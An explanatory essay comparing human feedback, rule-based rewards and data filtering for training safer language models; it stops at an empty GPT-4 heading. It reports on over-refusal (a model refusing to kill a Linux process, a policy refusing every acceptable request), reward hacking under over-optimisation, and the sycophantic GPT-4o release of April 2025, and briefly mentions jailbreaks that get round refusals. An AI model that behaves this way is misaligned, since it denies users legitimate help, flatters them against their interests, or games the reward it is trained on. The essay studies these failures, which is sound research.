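# Human feedback, rule-based reward models and dataset monitoring compared as ways to make AI models safe

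## What the three methods are and where each acts in training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rule-based reward models (RBRMs) and dataset monitoring are three ways of making a language model safer by changing how developers train it. With RLHF, people compare answers, and the model is then trained to give the kind they preferred. With a rule-based reward model, a second language model checks each answer against written rules, and the result counts towards the score that training is designed to raise. Dataset monitoring means inspecting, filtering, correcting and tracing the data a model learns from. OpenAI used all three on GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The methods do different jobs because of the order in which developers build a chat model.

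### From a text corpus to a chat model

Developers start with pretraining. They train a neural network on a very large text corpus, much of it from the web, adjusting its parameters (the numbers inside the network) so that it gets better at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, compares how two models responded to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, online gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through the later stages, gave only his name and dates in office.

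The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers keep the next-token objective but switch the data to example conversations in which an assistant answers well. This teaches the model the format, but the objective only makes the tokens of one particular answer more likely. It doesn't indicate that one fluent answer is better than another, or that an answer should be avoided.

Reinforcement learning supplies that signal. Researchers call the model in training the policy: given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible answer y, and so works as a rule for choosing answers. A reward is a number r(x, y) attached to an answer. Training repeats a short loop in which the policy generates several answers to a prompt, something scores them, and an algorithm changes the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Leaving aside the penalties that keep the policy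 from drifting too far, the aim is to maximise

J = the average of r(x, y), over the training prompts x and the policy's own answers y.

Almost everything then depends on where r comes from, since nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. In RLHF the number comes from a reward model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model that developers retrain to output a score. They fit it to preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt and a label for the better one. A rule-based reward model gets its number another way. A grader, which is a language model with written rules in its prompt, classifies the answer, and a formula turns the classification into a score. The two numbers can simply add up. At OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, used exactly that sum:

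total reward = score from the reward model + score from the rules.

A rule-based reward is normally an extra term inside an RLHF run, so it is misleading to say that one is used "instead" of the other. Mu and colleagues tested replacing human safety labels with rules, but in their main experiment human judgements of helpfulness still supplied the other half of the reward.

### Where each method acts

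"Dataset monitoring" has no fixed technical meaning. Here it covers filtering text before pretraining, checking the examples and labels that developers use afterwards, and data attribution, which means estimating which training examples caused a given behaviour. It does not cover watching users or screening a deployed model's outputs, which developers also call monitoring. OpenAI did this for GPT-4, using reviewers and classifiers to find misuse and suspending accounts. The same classifier can serve both purposes, but its use counts as dataset monitoring only if the result changes the training data and not just what happens to a user.

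| Stage | RLHF | Rule-based reward model | Dataset monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | No role | No role | Filters documents out of the corpus |
| Supervised fine-tuning | People write example answers | Rules can help select example answers written by a model | Checks the examples |
| Fitting the reward model | People rank answers | Usually no role | Checks the labels and their balance |
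| Reinforcement learning | The reward model scores answers | The grader's verdicts add to the score | Checks the choice of prompts |
| After training | No role | No role | Traces behaviour back to examples |

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is an early public account of using all three methods on one model. Before pretraining, OpenAI used classifiers and a word list to find documents highly likely to contain inappropriate erotic content, and removed them from the corpus. After pretraining, it relied mainly on RLHF. Human trainers wrote demonstrations and ranked outputs. OpenAI then trained a reward model to predict the average labeller's preference, and used reinforcement learning to train GPT-4 to score highly on it. OpenAI could steer the model's behaviour by telling its contractors to reward refusals of certain classes of request.

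After this, the model was still brittle, and it misbehaved on prompts where the instructions to labellers had been too vague. An early version also refused innocuous requests. OpenAI therefore added a rule-based reward model (RBRM) on a subset of the training prompts, in which GPT-4 itself graded answers by sorting them into categories from a human-written rubric. The model earned reward for refusing prompts known to be harmful and for not refusing prompts known to be safe.

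Making this work took a lot of data handling that doesn't clearly belong to either reward method. OpenAI used a moderation classifier, GPT-4 and human reviewers to sort prompts into content categories. It rewrote some of the preference data that conflicted with the rules. It also had its models turn disallowed requests into nearly identical harmless ones, so that training would cover both kinds.

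OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and followed OpenAI's policies on sensitive requests, such as those about medical advice or self-harm, 29% more often. On RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of text openings that tend to draw out toxic continuations, GPT-4 produced toxic output 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. But these figures compare two finished models that differ in much more than safety training. OpenAI published no version of GPT-4 with one method removed, and it withheld the details of how it built its datasets, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the filter, the human rankings and the rules each contributed.

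### Why the methods are not parallel

Data affects what a model can learn, while rewards affect which of its possible answers it gives. GPT-4 offers some evidence for this distinction. On the multiple-choice exam questions that OpenAI tried, the base model and the RLHF model did equally well on average, and OpenAI concluded that the ability came mainly from pretraining. Fine-tuning changed GPT-4's behaviour, but OpenAI warned that the underlying capabilities, including the potential to generate harmful content, "remain latent". Jailbreaks, prompts built to get around a model's refusals, could still make it produce that content.

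Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the policy produces during training, so it can't reinforce short, polite refusals if the policy never generates them. This is why OpenAI mixed synthetic examples of the refusal style it wanted into GPT-4's supervised fine-tuning, before it applied the rewards.

Filtering prevents the model from learning anything directly from the removed text, which rewards cannot do once the model has trained on it. But filtering does not teach the model how to answer. For example, removing erotic stories from the corpus does not show the model how to respond when a user writes that they want to hurt themselves. For that, a developer needs example answers, rewards or both.

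I would not push the division too far, and neither does the literature.

Lambert uses the term "elicitation" for the view that later training only draws out what the base model already contains, and he expects this to hold only where later training is light. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, took about 147,000 GPU hours, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain the underlying model. Developers have since used far more computing time for this stage, much of it on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer and supply the reward. With enough of this training, rewards start to build new abilities as well as select among existing ones.

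The methods also depend on each other. RLHF needs preference pairs, which somebody has to check. Rule-based rewards also need data. Mu and colleagues labelled 518 answers by hand to tune their grader's prompts, and used about 6,700 conversations as safety prompts. When they kept the rules fixed and changed only the ratio of prompts that called for refusal to prompts that called for an answer, the trained model moved along a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal.

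### Two errors and one score

Safety training can produce a model that answers requests it should refuse, which is called harmful compliance, or one that refuses requests it should answer, which is called over-refusal. For example, an early version of GPT-4 refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes, calling them "illegal or harmful products", while a later version listed tobacco shops and duty-free stores. Lambert reproduces a chat model's reply to a user who asked how to kill a Linux process, a routine way of stopping a program. The model refused to help harm "Linux processes or any other living being".

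Lambert argues that such replies come from the developer's data guidelines, which set the balance between caution and usefulness, rather than from RLHF as a technique. The instructions and filters around a deployed model add to the effect.

Measuring only one of the errors invites a cheap solution, so Mu and colleagues measured both. Their safety rate S is the percentage of answers that contain no disallowed content. Their usefulness rate U is the percentage of answers to acceptable requests that are not refusals. They combined the two in an F1 score, the harmonic mean:

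F1 = 2 × S × U / (S + U).

The harmonic mean is lower than the ordinary average when the two rates differ. A model with 90% on both rates scores 90, while one with 100% on safety and 80% on usefulness scores 88.9, although both have an ordinary average of 90. A model that refuses everything has S = 100% and U = 0%, so its F1 is 2 × 100 × 0 / 100 = 0, while its ordinary average is 50.

After their first training run on human safety labels, Mu and colleagues found that the policy refused every acceptable request in their evaluation set, although its safety score was "perfect". Counting only harmful answers would not have revealed this problem. They traced it to the preference data, in which annotators had ranked many good refusals highly but had supplied too few examples of bad ones, meaning refusals of harmless requests. The reward model therefore gave refusals of safe requests almost the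 same score as helpful answers. Safety examples made up only 1% of the reward model's data, but the imbalance among them was enough to cause the excessive refusals.

F1 depends on the mix of test prompts. In the human evaluation that Mu and colleagues ran, 283 prompts deserved an answer and 70 deserved a refusal. S counts every answer without disallowed content, so a model that complied with all 353 requests would fail on at most the 70 harmful ones, assuming its other answers contained no disallowed content. Its S would be about 80%, its U 100% and its F1 about 89. These figures are arithmetic from their definitions; they did not test such a model. A model that refused everything would score 0, so on this mix F1 penalizes refusing too much far more than refusing too little. F1 also ignores severity, although a usable recipe for a nerve agent is a worse outcome than an unhelpful reply about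 Linux. For both reasons, S and U deserve at least as much attention as F1.

Later work supports measuring over-refusal alongside safety. *STAR-S* (2026), which trains models to reason over safety rules, plots resistance to jailbreaks against over-refusal. In one experiment, removing the general rules from the rule set lowered the safety score only slightly, from 93.56 to 92.92, but raised over-refusal from 11.64% to 15.87%, so measuring safety alone would have missed most of the damage.

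Developers and outside testers still report both errors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reported that the model rarely refused benign requests and that its rate of harmless responses in single exchanges was slightly below its predecessor's. When Anthropic tested it as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production, the model helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks most often of the models compared, and refused malicious requests least often. In December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a public index that also scores models on refusing harmful requests while answering harmless ones.

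Counting refusals treats every request as one the model should either answer or refuse. It doesn't record partial answers, which are sometimes the best response. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* (August 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user may be preparing for a public holiday or building explosives. For GPT-5, OpenAI moved from training the model to refuse towards training it to be as helpful as it can within safety limits. OpenAI says, based on its own tests, that this improved both safety and helpfulness.

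## How reinforcement learning from human feedback works and where it misleads

In RLHF, the reward is based on people's choices between pairs of answers. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed the approach on simulated robots and Atari games. They wanted to teach tasks, such as a robot backflip, that people can recognise when done well but can't easily demonstrate or reduce to a formula. Contractors compared pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds on average to pick the better one. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward. People judged less than 1% of what the trained systems did, and about an hour of feedback was enough for the backflip.

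*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) used it at Anthropic to train an assistant to be useful and safe. Many later RLHF runs follow the same steps, with more data and different algorithms.

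### From comparisons to a score

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model then produced four to nine answers to each prompt, and a contractor ranked them. A ranking of four answers yields six preference pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The reward model learned from these pairs, which came from about 33,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning then ran on 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels because the reward model could score the policy's answers.

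To fit the reward model, developers minimise a loss over the preference pairs. For one pair it is

loss = −log σ(r_better − r_worse), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r_better is the score of the answer the rater chose and r_worse is the score of the other. The function σ turns the difference between them into a predicted probability that a rater would make that choice. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

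Suppose the reward model gives 1.2 to the chosen answer and 0.2 to the rejected one. The gap is 1 and σ(1) = 0.731, so the model predicts that about 73% of raters would make the same choice. The loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313. If the rater clicked the wrong button, so that the label is reversed but the scores are the same, the predicted probability of the recorded choice is 0.269 and the loss is 1.313. The wrong label also affects training more, because the slope of the loss, which determines how much one example changes the scores, is 0.731 for the reversed label and 0.269 for the correct one. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the rater had answered at random, so that no single surprising choice could change the scores too much.

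Two features of the loss matter for safety. First, it depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. A reward model can therefore rank two dangerous answers correctly without having any score below which an answer is unacceptable. Second, the loss may not reflect how much each comparison matters. Bai and colleagues let raters say how strongly they preferred an answer and dropped the weakest preferences, but they gave all the remaining pairs equal weight, so a preference for a better-organised packing list counted as much as a choice between a refusal and help with a robbery.

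### The penalty for drifting

A reward model is reliable only on answers resembling those it was fitted to. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a reference model, normally the fine-tuned model from which training started. The objective becomes

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy, reference).

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], where π(y|x) and π_ref(y|x) are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to answer y for prompt x. The divergence is zero when the two models are identical. The number β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for drifting from the reference model. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), this penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate and preserves some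 variety instead of letting the policy collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

This objective has an exact solution. The best possible policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer starts from its old probability, which training multiplies by an exponential of its score.

In a simple example, a prompt has only two possible answers. The reference model gives the bad answer with probability 0.1 and the good one with probability 0.9, but the reward model wrongly scores the bad answer 1 point higher. At β = 0.5, the bad answer's weight is 0.1 × e² = 0.739 and the good answer's is 0.9, so the bad answer's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.739 / 1.639 = 0.45.

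| β | Multiplier for the bad answer, exp(1/β) | Its probability after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | above 0.999 |

The reward model overrates the bad answer by one point in every row. The policy gives that answer occasionally under a strong penalty and almost always under a weak one. But a strong penalty would reduce the effect of a deserved one-point advantage just as much, so β can't be set high for safety alone.

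Real training runs stop before they reach this optimum. Bai and colleagues used a penalty coefficient of 0.001, at which the formula would put nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring answer. Their divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was less than 0.1 reward points, and they suspected that it "might actually be wholly unnecessary". The length of the run did most to limit how far their policy moved.

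Rafailov and colleagues also rearranged the exact solution to express the reward in terms of the policy. A developer can then put the policy's own probabilities into the preference loss and train on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. They called this direct preference optimization (DPO). It is simpler to run, but it learns from the same human choices, so errors in those choices carry over.

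### What human judges contribute

Human feedback can capture qualities that nobody has written down as a rule. Bai and colleagues expected it to be most useful where people have intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate". For example, most people can pick the more tactful of two replies to someone who has just lost a job, but few could write a specification that separates them. Bai and colleagues relied on such intuitions so heavily that they mostly let their crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

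When judging general quality, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3 at the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, which suggests that the model had learned more than the tastes of the people who trained it.

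The safety results were more modest. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when both were instructed to be respectful, and it showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias. These results are a weak test of the method because Ouyang and colleagues had told contractors to put helpfulness ahead of avoiding harm when the two conflicted during training. Bai and colleagues did train for harmlessness, and their assistant was much harder to provoke into harmful answers than a version trained only for helpfulness. Crowdworkers still rated it as very helpful.

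Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure aligned the model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not with any broader notion of human values. More than 96% of their data was in English.

### Gaps in the instructions

When instructions leave something out, annotators fill the gap with their own assumptions. In one experiment by Mu and colleagues at OpenAI, annotators ranked replies to users who had mentioned self-harm, and some favoured replies that gave the number of a US suicide hotline. That was a reasonable choice for American users, but the number is useless to people in other countries. A reward model fitted to such rankings cannot distinguish "offers a route to help" from "gives this telephone number", so the policy learns to give everybody the number. Mu and colleagues warn that such gaps can also make a model overly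 cautious or judgmental in tone.

Even careful raters struggle with vague questions. Ouyang and colleagues first asked contractors whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how somebody might use the text. They replaced it with narrower ones, such as whether the output denigrates a protected class or encourages violence. Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers sometimes got confused when asked both to provoke a model into harmful behaviour and to choose the least harmful reply.

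Better instructions for annotators can improve human feedback. In a simplified version of the instructions Mu and colleagues describe, annotators score answers to a request the model should refuse on a scale from 1 to 7. A short apology with a statement that the model can't help gets 7. Each undesirable trait, such as a judgmental tone, lowers the score by one point, and anything containing disallowed content gets 1. Annotators also need worked examples. Ouyang and colleagues added a screening test, training for new contractors and a shared chat room where contractors could ask questions.

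Precise instructions help, but when the policy changes, or somebody spots a mistake like the hotline number, the developer often has to relabel old data or collect new data. They also leave less room for the unwritten judgement that made human feedback attractive, since an annotator who deducts one point per listed fault is mostly applying a checklist. That seems acceptable for refusals, where a developer usually knows what it wants, but less clearly so for tact or humour.

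### Raters who disagree

Even with training and instructions, people disagree. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and that a second group, who had contributed no training data, did so 77.3% of the time. Bai and colleagues found that their crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's own researchers only about 63% of the time, when random guessing would give 50%. Bai's team had chosen the crowdworkers for the quality of their writing and had not filtered them for agreement.

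Disagreement among the people giving feedback limits what a reward model can learn. InstructGPT's reward models correctly predicted the choices of contractors who supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, about as often as contractors agreed with each other. Accuracy fell to 69.6% for other contractors.

When a reward model disagrees with a human label, it can be hard to tell which is wrong. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) took 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's published preference data and scored them with a small open reward model trained partly on those pairs. In 26% of pairs, the model scored the rejected answer above the chosen one. Some of these mismatches came from errors in the model, since rewriting answers in a more positive tone made the mismatches worse. But when GPT-4 Turbo labeled the pairs independently, it agreed with the human on only 34% of the pairs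 where the reward model disagreed with the human label both before and after training on this dataset, compared with 86% of the pairs where the reward model agreed both times. Revel and colleagues attribute part of the problem to ambiguous entries. Two models can share a bias, so their agreement doesn't prove that the humans were wrong, but it does identify pairs that should be reread.

Other disagreements reflect real differences in preference rather than errors. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 textbook, warns against treating every disagreement as random noise, because a reward model can have high average accuracy and still fail systematically for a minority of raters. Training then exaggerates the majority's view, as the two formulas above show. If 80% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the loss is lowest when A scores log 4, or about 1.39, above B. With β = 1, optimal training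 multiplies the odds of A by 4, which matches the raters' split if the two answers started out equally likely. With β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 4 to the tenth power, more than a million, so the policy practically never gives B even though 20% of raters prefer it.

The textbook suggests measuring the reward model's uncertainty, fitting separate preference models for different groups, or imposing explicit constraints. With any of these, the developer has to decide whose view prevails, which would otherwise be settled unnoticed by averaging.

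Some of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness comes from asking raters to judge both with one question. Bai and colleagues collected separate comparisons for each quality and found that a reward model trained on one did much worse than chance on the other, as one would expect if the most helpful answer to a dangerous request is often the most harmful. They nevertheless trained a single reward model on the mixture, which larger models handled better. Mu and colleagues cite earlier work that separates the two signals, and they trained their own helpfulness reward model without unsafe requests. Separate scores let a developer see which quality is getting worse during training and adjust the balance without relabelling data, but the developer still has to decide what the balance should be.

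Bai and colleagues ran into this problem earlier in their project. Many of their policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. They concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A reply such as "I can't answer that" earns a high harmlessness score and is easy to learn. Their data didn't show the model a better response, because crowdworkers in the harmlessness task had chosen the more harmful reply at each turn, which steered conversations away from skilful handling of harmful requests. Using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning partly fixed the problem. They recommended asking raters to choose the best reply instead of the worst.

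### Too much optimisation

The therapy replies are one case of a general problem called over-optimisation, in which a policy's score on the reward model keeps rising after the quality it is meant to measure has stopped improving or begun to fall. This form of reward hacking can happen even when every label is correct, because a reward model fitted to a limited set of answers is bound to overrate some answers outside that set, and training makes the policy more likely to produce those overrated answers.

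Measuring overoptimisation with people is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and measured how the gold score changed.

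It rose, then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, the gold score followed

R(d) = d × (a − b × d),

where a and b depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = a / 2b and is back at its starting level by d = a / b, after which the extra optimisation has left the user worse off than none. For reinforcement learning the fitted curve was d × (a − b × log d), which also rises and then falls. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000, where it still held, so they hadn't merely drawn a curve through known points.

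Larger reward models and more data delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. Making the policy larger, from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters, didn't make over-optimisation noticeably worse, which surprised the researchers. For a given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the drift penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. The researchers cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings. A larger limitation is that the experiment used a model in place of human raters, so the feedback had none of the fatigue or inconsistency of real people.

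Bai and colleagues saw a similar pattern with labels from real people. They split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained policies against one while checking them with the other. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first kept rising without a matching rise in the second. Since the two reward models could make the same mistakes, this comparison probably understates the problem.

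Researchers still treat reward hacking as unsolved. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) states that the drift penalty significantly reduces reward hacking but also limits what the policy can learn. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' result, since stopping early likewise prevents a decline but gives up later gains. The 2025 paper proposes a looser constraint and cites evidence that averaging or otherwise combining several reward models helps, presumably because they are less likely to overrate the same answer. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) penalises large gradients, which indicate that small changes in the policy would greatly alter its reward. The aim is to steer training towards regions where the reward model is more accurate. The paper reports better results than the drift penalty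 across a range of experiments. However, a GPT model judged the answers in the RLHF tests, and it may be an imperfect judge too, so people might not agree about which answers were better.

Fresh human data is the remedy with the most direct evidence. Roughly every week, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare answers from their latest policies, then refitted the reward model and trained again. This collects labels on the high-scoring answers where the old reward model was least reliable. To check that the gain didn't come just from more data, they trained two policies on about 44,000 comparisons each, one using only early data and the other an even mixture of early and later rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second. But the labels get harder to predict as answers improve. The final reward model correctly predicted 74% of the earliest comparisons and 67% of the latest.

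The reward score is still not a safe measure of success. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends judging the finished model with adversarial prompts, separate safety tests and human comparisons kept out of training.

### Approval of agreeable answers

Better optimisation doesn't help when raters prefer the wrong thing. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false. Sharma and colleagues (2024) analysed existing preference data and found that raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites this result as evidence that human judgements contribute to sycophancy. It argues that shifts in the rater's state can also bias preferences, and proposes an audit to look for them.

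Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training turns such a bias into behaviour. Consider a prompt that contains a false belief, and let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with it. Optimal training with the drift penalty changes that share by

p × (1 − p) × (m_agree − m_correct) / Z,

where m_agree is the average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers, m_correct is the same average over answers that correct the user, and Z is the average over all answers. With the numbers from the earlier example (p = 0.1, an advantage of 1 point and β = 0.5), the change is 0.35, which takes the share from 0.10 to 0.45 as before.

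If the starting model has learned the fact and rarely agrees with a user who gets it wrong, p is close to zero and moderate training has little to amplify. The exponential also gives extra weight to the highest scores, so a few agreeable answers with very high rewards can outweigh the corrections even if the reward model scores corrections higher on average. Checking average scores may therefore miss this problem when training optimizes strongly for reward.

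To measure how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement earned the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Optimising for reward by picking the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger sets made the chosen answer more sycophantic on those prompts, and less sycophantic on prompts where correction scored higher. The proportion may differ for answers that models produce without such instructions, because Shapira and colleagues told a model to write both kinds.

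Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters reward agreement. Supportive answers are pleasant to read, and a rater who shares the user's misconception will think the agreeing answer is right. They conjecture that, if the second reason matters much, sycophancy is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, but they did not test this. The conjecture would apply to Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers, who chatted with the model and rated its replies, and even more to ordinary users who click a thumbs-up under an answer to their own question.

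One remedy is to have someone else rate the answers. Another is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, but they did not train a model with it. The penalty requires a detector for such agreement, which is hard to build because an answer can endorse a belief by what it leaves out. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may also learn to exploit its mistakes. The researchers also see their results as a reason to base some supervision on explicit rules, which need not inherit the raters' bias.

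### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI described this as a safety concern, partly because many of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had begun to use it for deeply personal advice.

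OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since its launch in May 2024. For each one, it tested many small changes separately, then combined them. Reinforcement learning used several reward signals, such as whether answers were correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The weight given to each signal shaped the model's final behaviour.

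The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users give to answers in ChatGPT. OpenAI had reason to think this useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The same update changed how the model used memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and the thumbs data probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

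That can happen even if nobody changes the older reward. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest correction 1 point above a flattering answer, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.4, the correction's total score is 0.2 points higher. At a weight of 0.6, it is 0.2 points lower. With β = 0.1 and two answers that start out equally likely, the flattering answer's probability after training is 12% at a weight of 0.4 and 88% at 0.6. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published its weights.

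OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. The model did well on the standard evaluations of capability and behaviour, but none of those required for a launch measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec explicitly discourages it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a release focused on harm done by malicious users, but a sycophantic model can also hurt users who mean no harm. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who received the new model seemed to like it. That test relied on measures such as thumbs-up rates and side-by-side preferences, so it had much the same bias as the new reward and was unlikely to reveal that the model pleased users too much.

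The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who said that the model "felt" slightly off. Their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and nobody flagged sycophancy as such. OpenAI chose to rely on its favourable numbers instead, and later described that as "the wrong call".

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before every conversation) to reduce the worst effects. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

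OpenAI's first, shorter explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, to revise training and system prompts so as to steer the model away from sycophancy, and to let users choose among several default personalities. The statement of 2 May dealt more with how OpenAI decides to release a model. The company undertook to:

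- treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good;
- add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and improve its other tests of behaviour;
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before general release;
- announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

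OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the thumbs signal while keeping the other changes. The signal plausibly contributed, which fits what Shapira and colleagues later found, but its effect remains unmeasured. The failure of the release process is better documented because OpenAI described its own decision. The first promise is the most relevant to what went wrong, since in April the company already knew of its testers' doubts and released the model anyway.

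## How a rule-based reward model scores an answer

A preference label records which answer a rater liked better, but not why. With a rule-based reward model, developers first write rules that state the reasons for preferring an answer. In the first systems, people judged answers against the rules. OpenAI later used a language model to do this.

### Sparrow: rules judged by people

Sparrow was a DeepMind chatbot that answered factual questions and could search the web. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) split the aim of helpful, correct and harmless conversation into 23 short rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening" and "Do not offer financial advice". An annotator could apply each rule without having read the others.

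An annotator saw one rule, tried to talk Sparrow into breaking it, and then recorded whether it had. The researchers used these verdicts to train a rule reward model, which took a conversation and the text of a rule and estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken that rule. Because the rule was part of the input, one model could cover all 23 rules. A separate preference reward model learned from comparisons between answers. During reinforcement learning, Sparrow's reward was the sum of the preference score and the average rule score, both rescaled to a common range, plus small programmed rewards for valid and concise replies.

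Glaese and colleagues also tested whether specific rules work better than a general one. They collected 1,078 conversations. In about half, annotators tried to make the model break a specific rule, and in the rest they tried to make it say anything harmful. Other raters then judged the conversations against every rule. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between raters was 0.53 on whether the model had broken any specific rule and 0.37 on whether it had said something harmful in general. The confidence intervals came close to overlapping but did not.

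The specific rules also made better training data. A classifier given the text of each rule had an AUC of 0.85, meaning it ranked a random bad conversation above a random good one 85% of the time. A classifier trained only on "safe" and "unsafe" labels for the same conversations scored 0.77. The rule-based classifier scored 0.81 even with half the data.

Specific rules miss any harm that nobody thought to include. At least 19 of 566 conversations aimed at the general rule contained harms that no specific rule covered. Glaese and colleagues therefore saw the general rule as useful for finding new specific ones.

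When annotators tried to make the finished model, Sparrow, break a particular rule, it did so in 8% of conversations. Training on preferences alone had made its answers more popular but increased violations, and adding the rule scores reduced those violations. However, Sparrow got no better at following the rules against stereotypes, insults, and medical or legal advice. The researchers had collected less data on these rules, partly to protect annotators from distressing material. Checking conversations one at a time also can't reveal a pattern across many. On one test of gender stereotypes, Sparrow's bias score rose from 0.06 to 0.10 after reinforcement learning.

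Averaging the rule scores has a drawback too, because every rule counts equally. With 23 rules, a violation that is certain lowers the average by only 1/23, or about 0.04 before rescaling, whether it is a threat or a claim to have personal opinions. The procedure also didn't check whether the combined reward ranked good answers above bad ones. According to Mu and colleagues, people had to annotate more than 14,000 conversations for Sparrow.

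### GPT-4: a model applies the rubric

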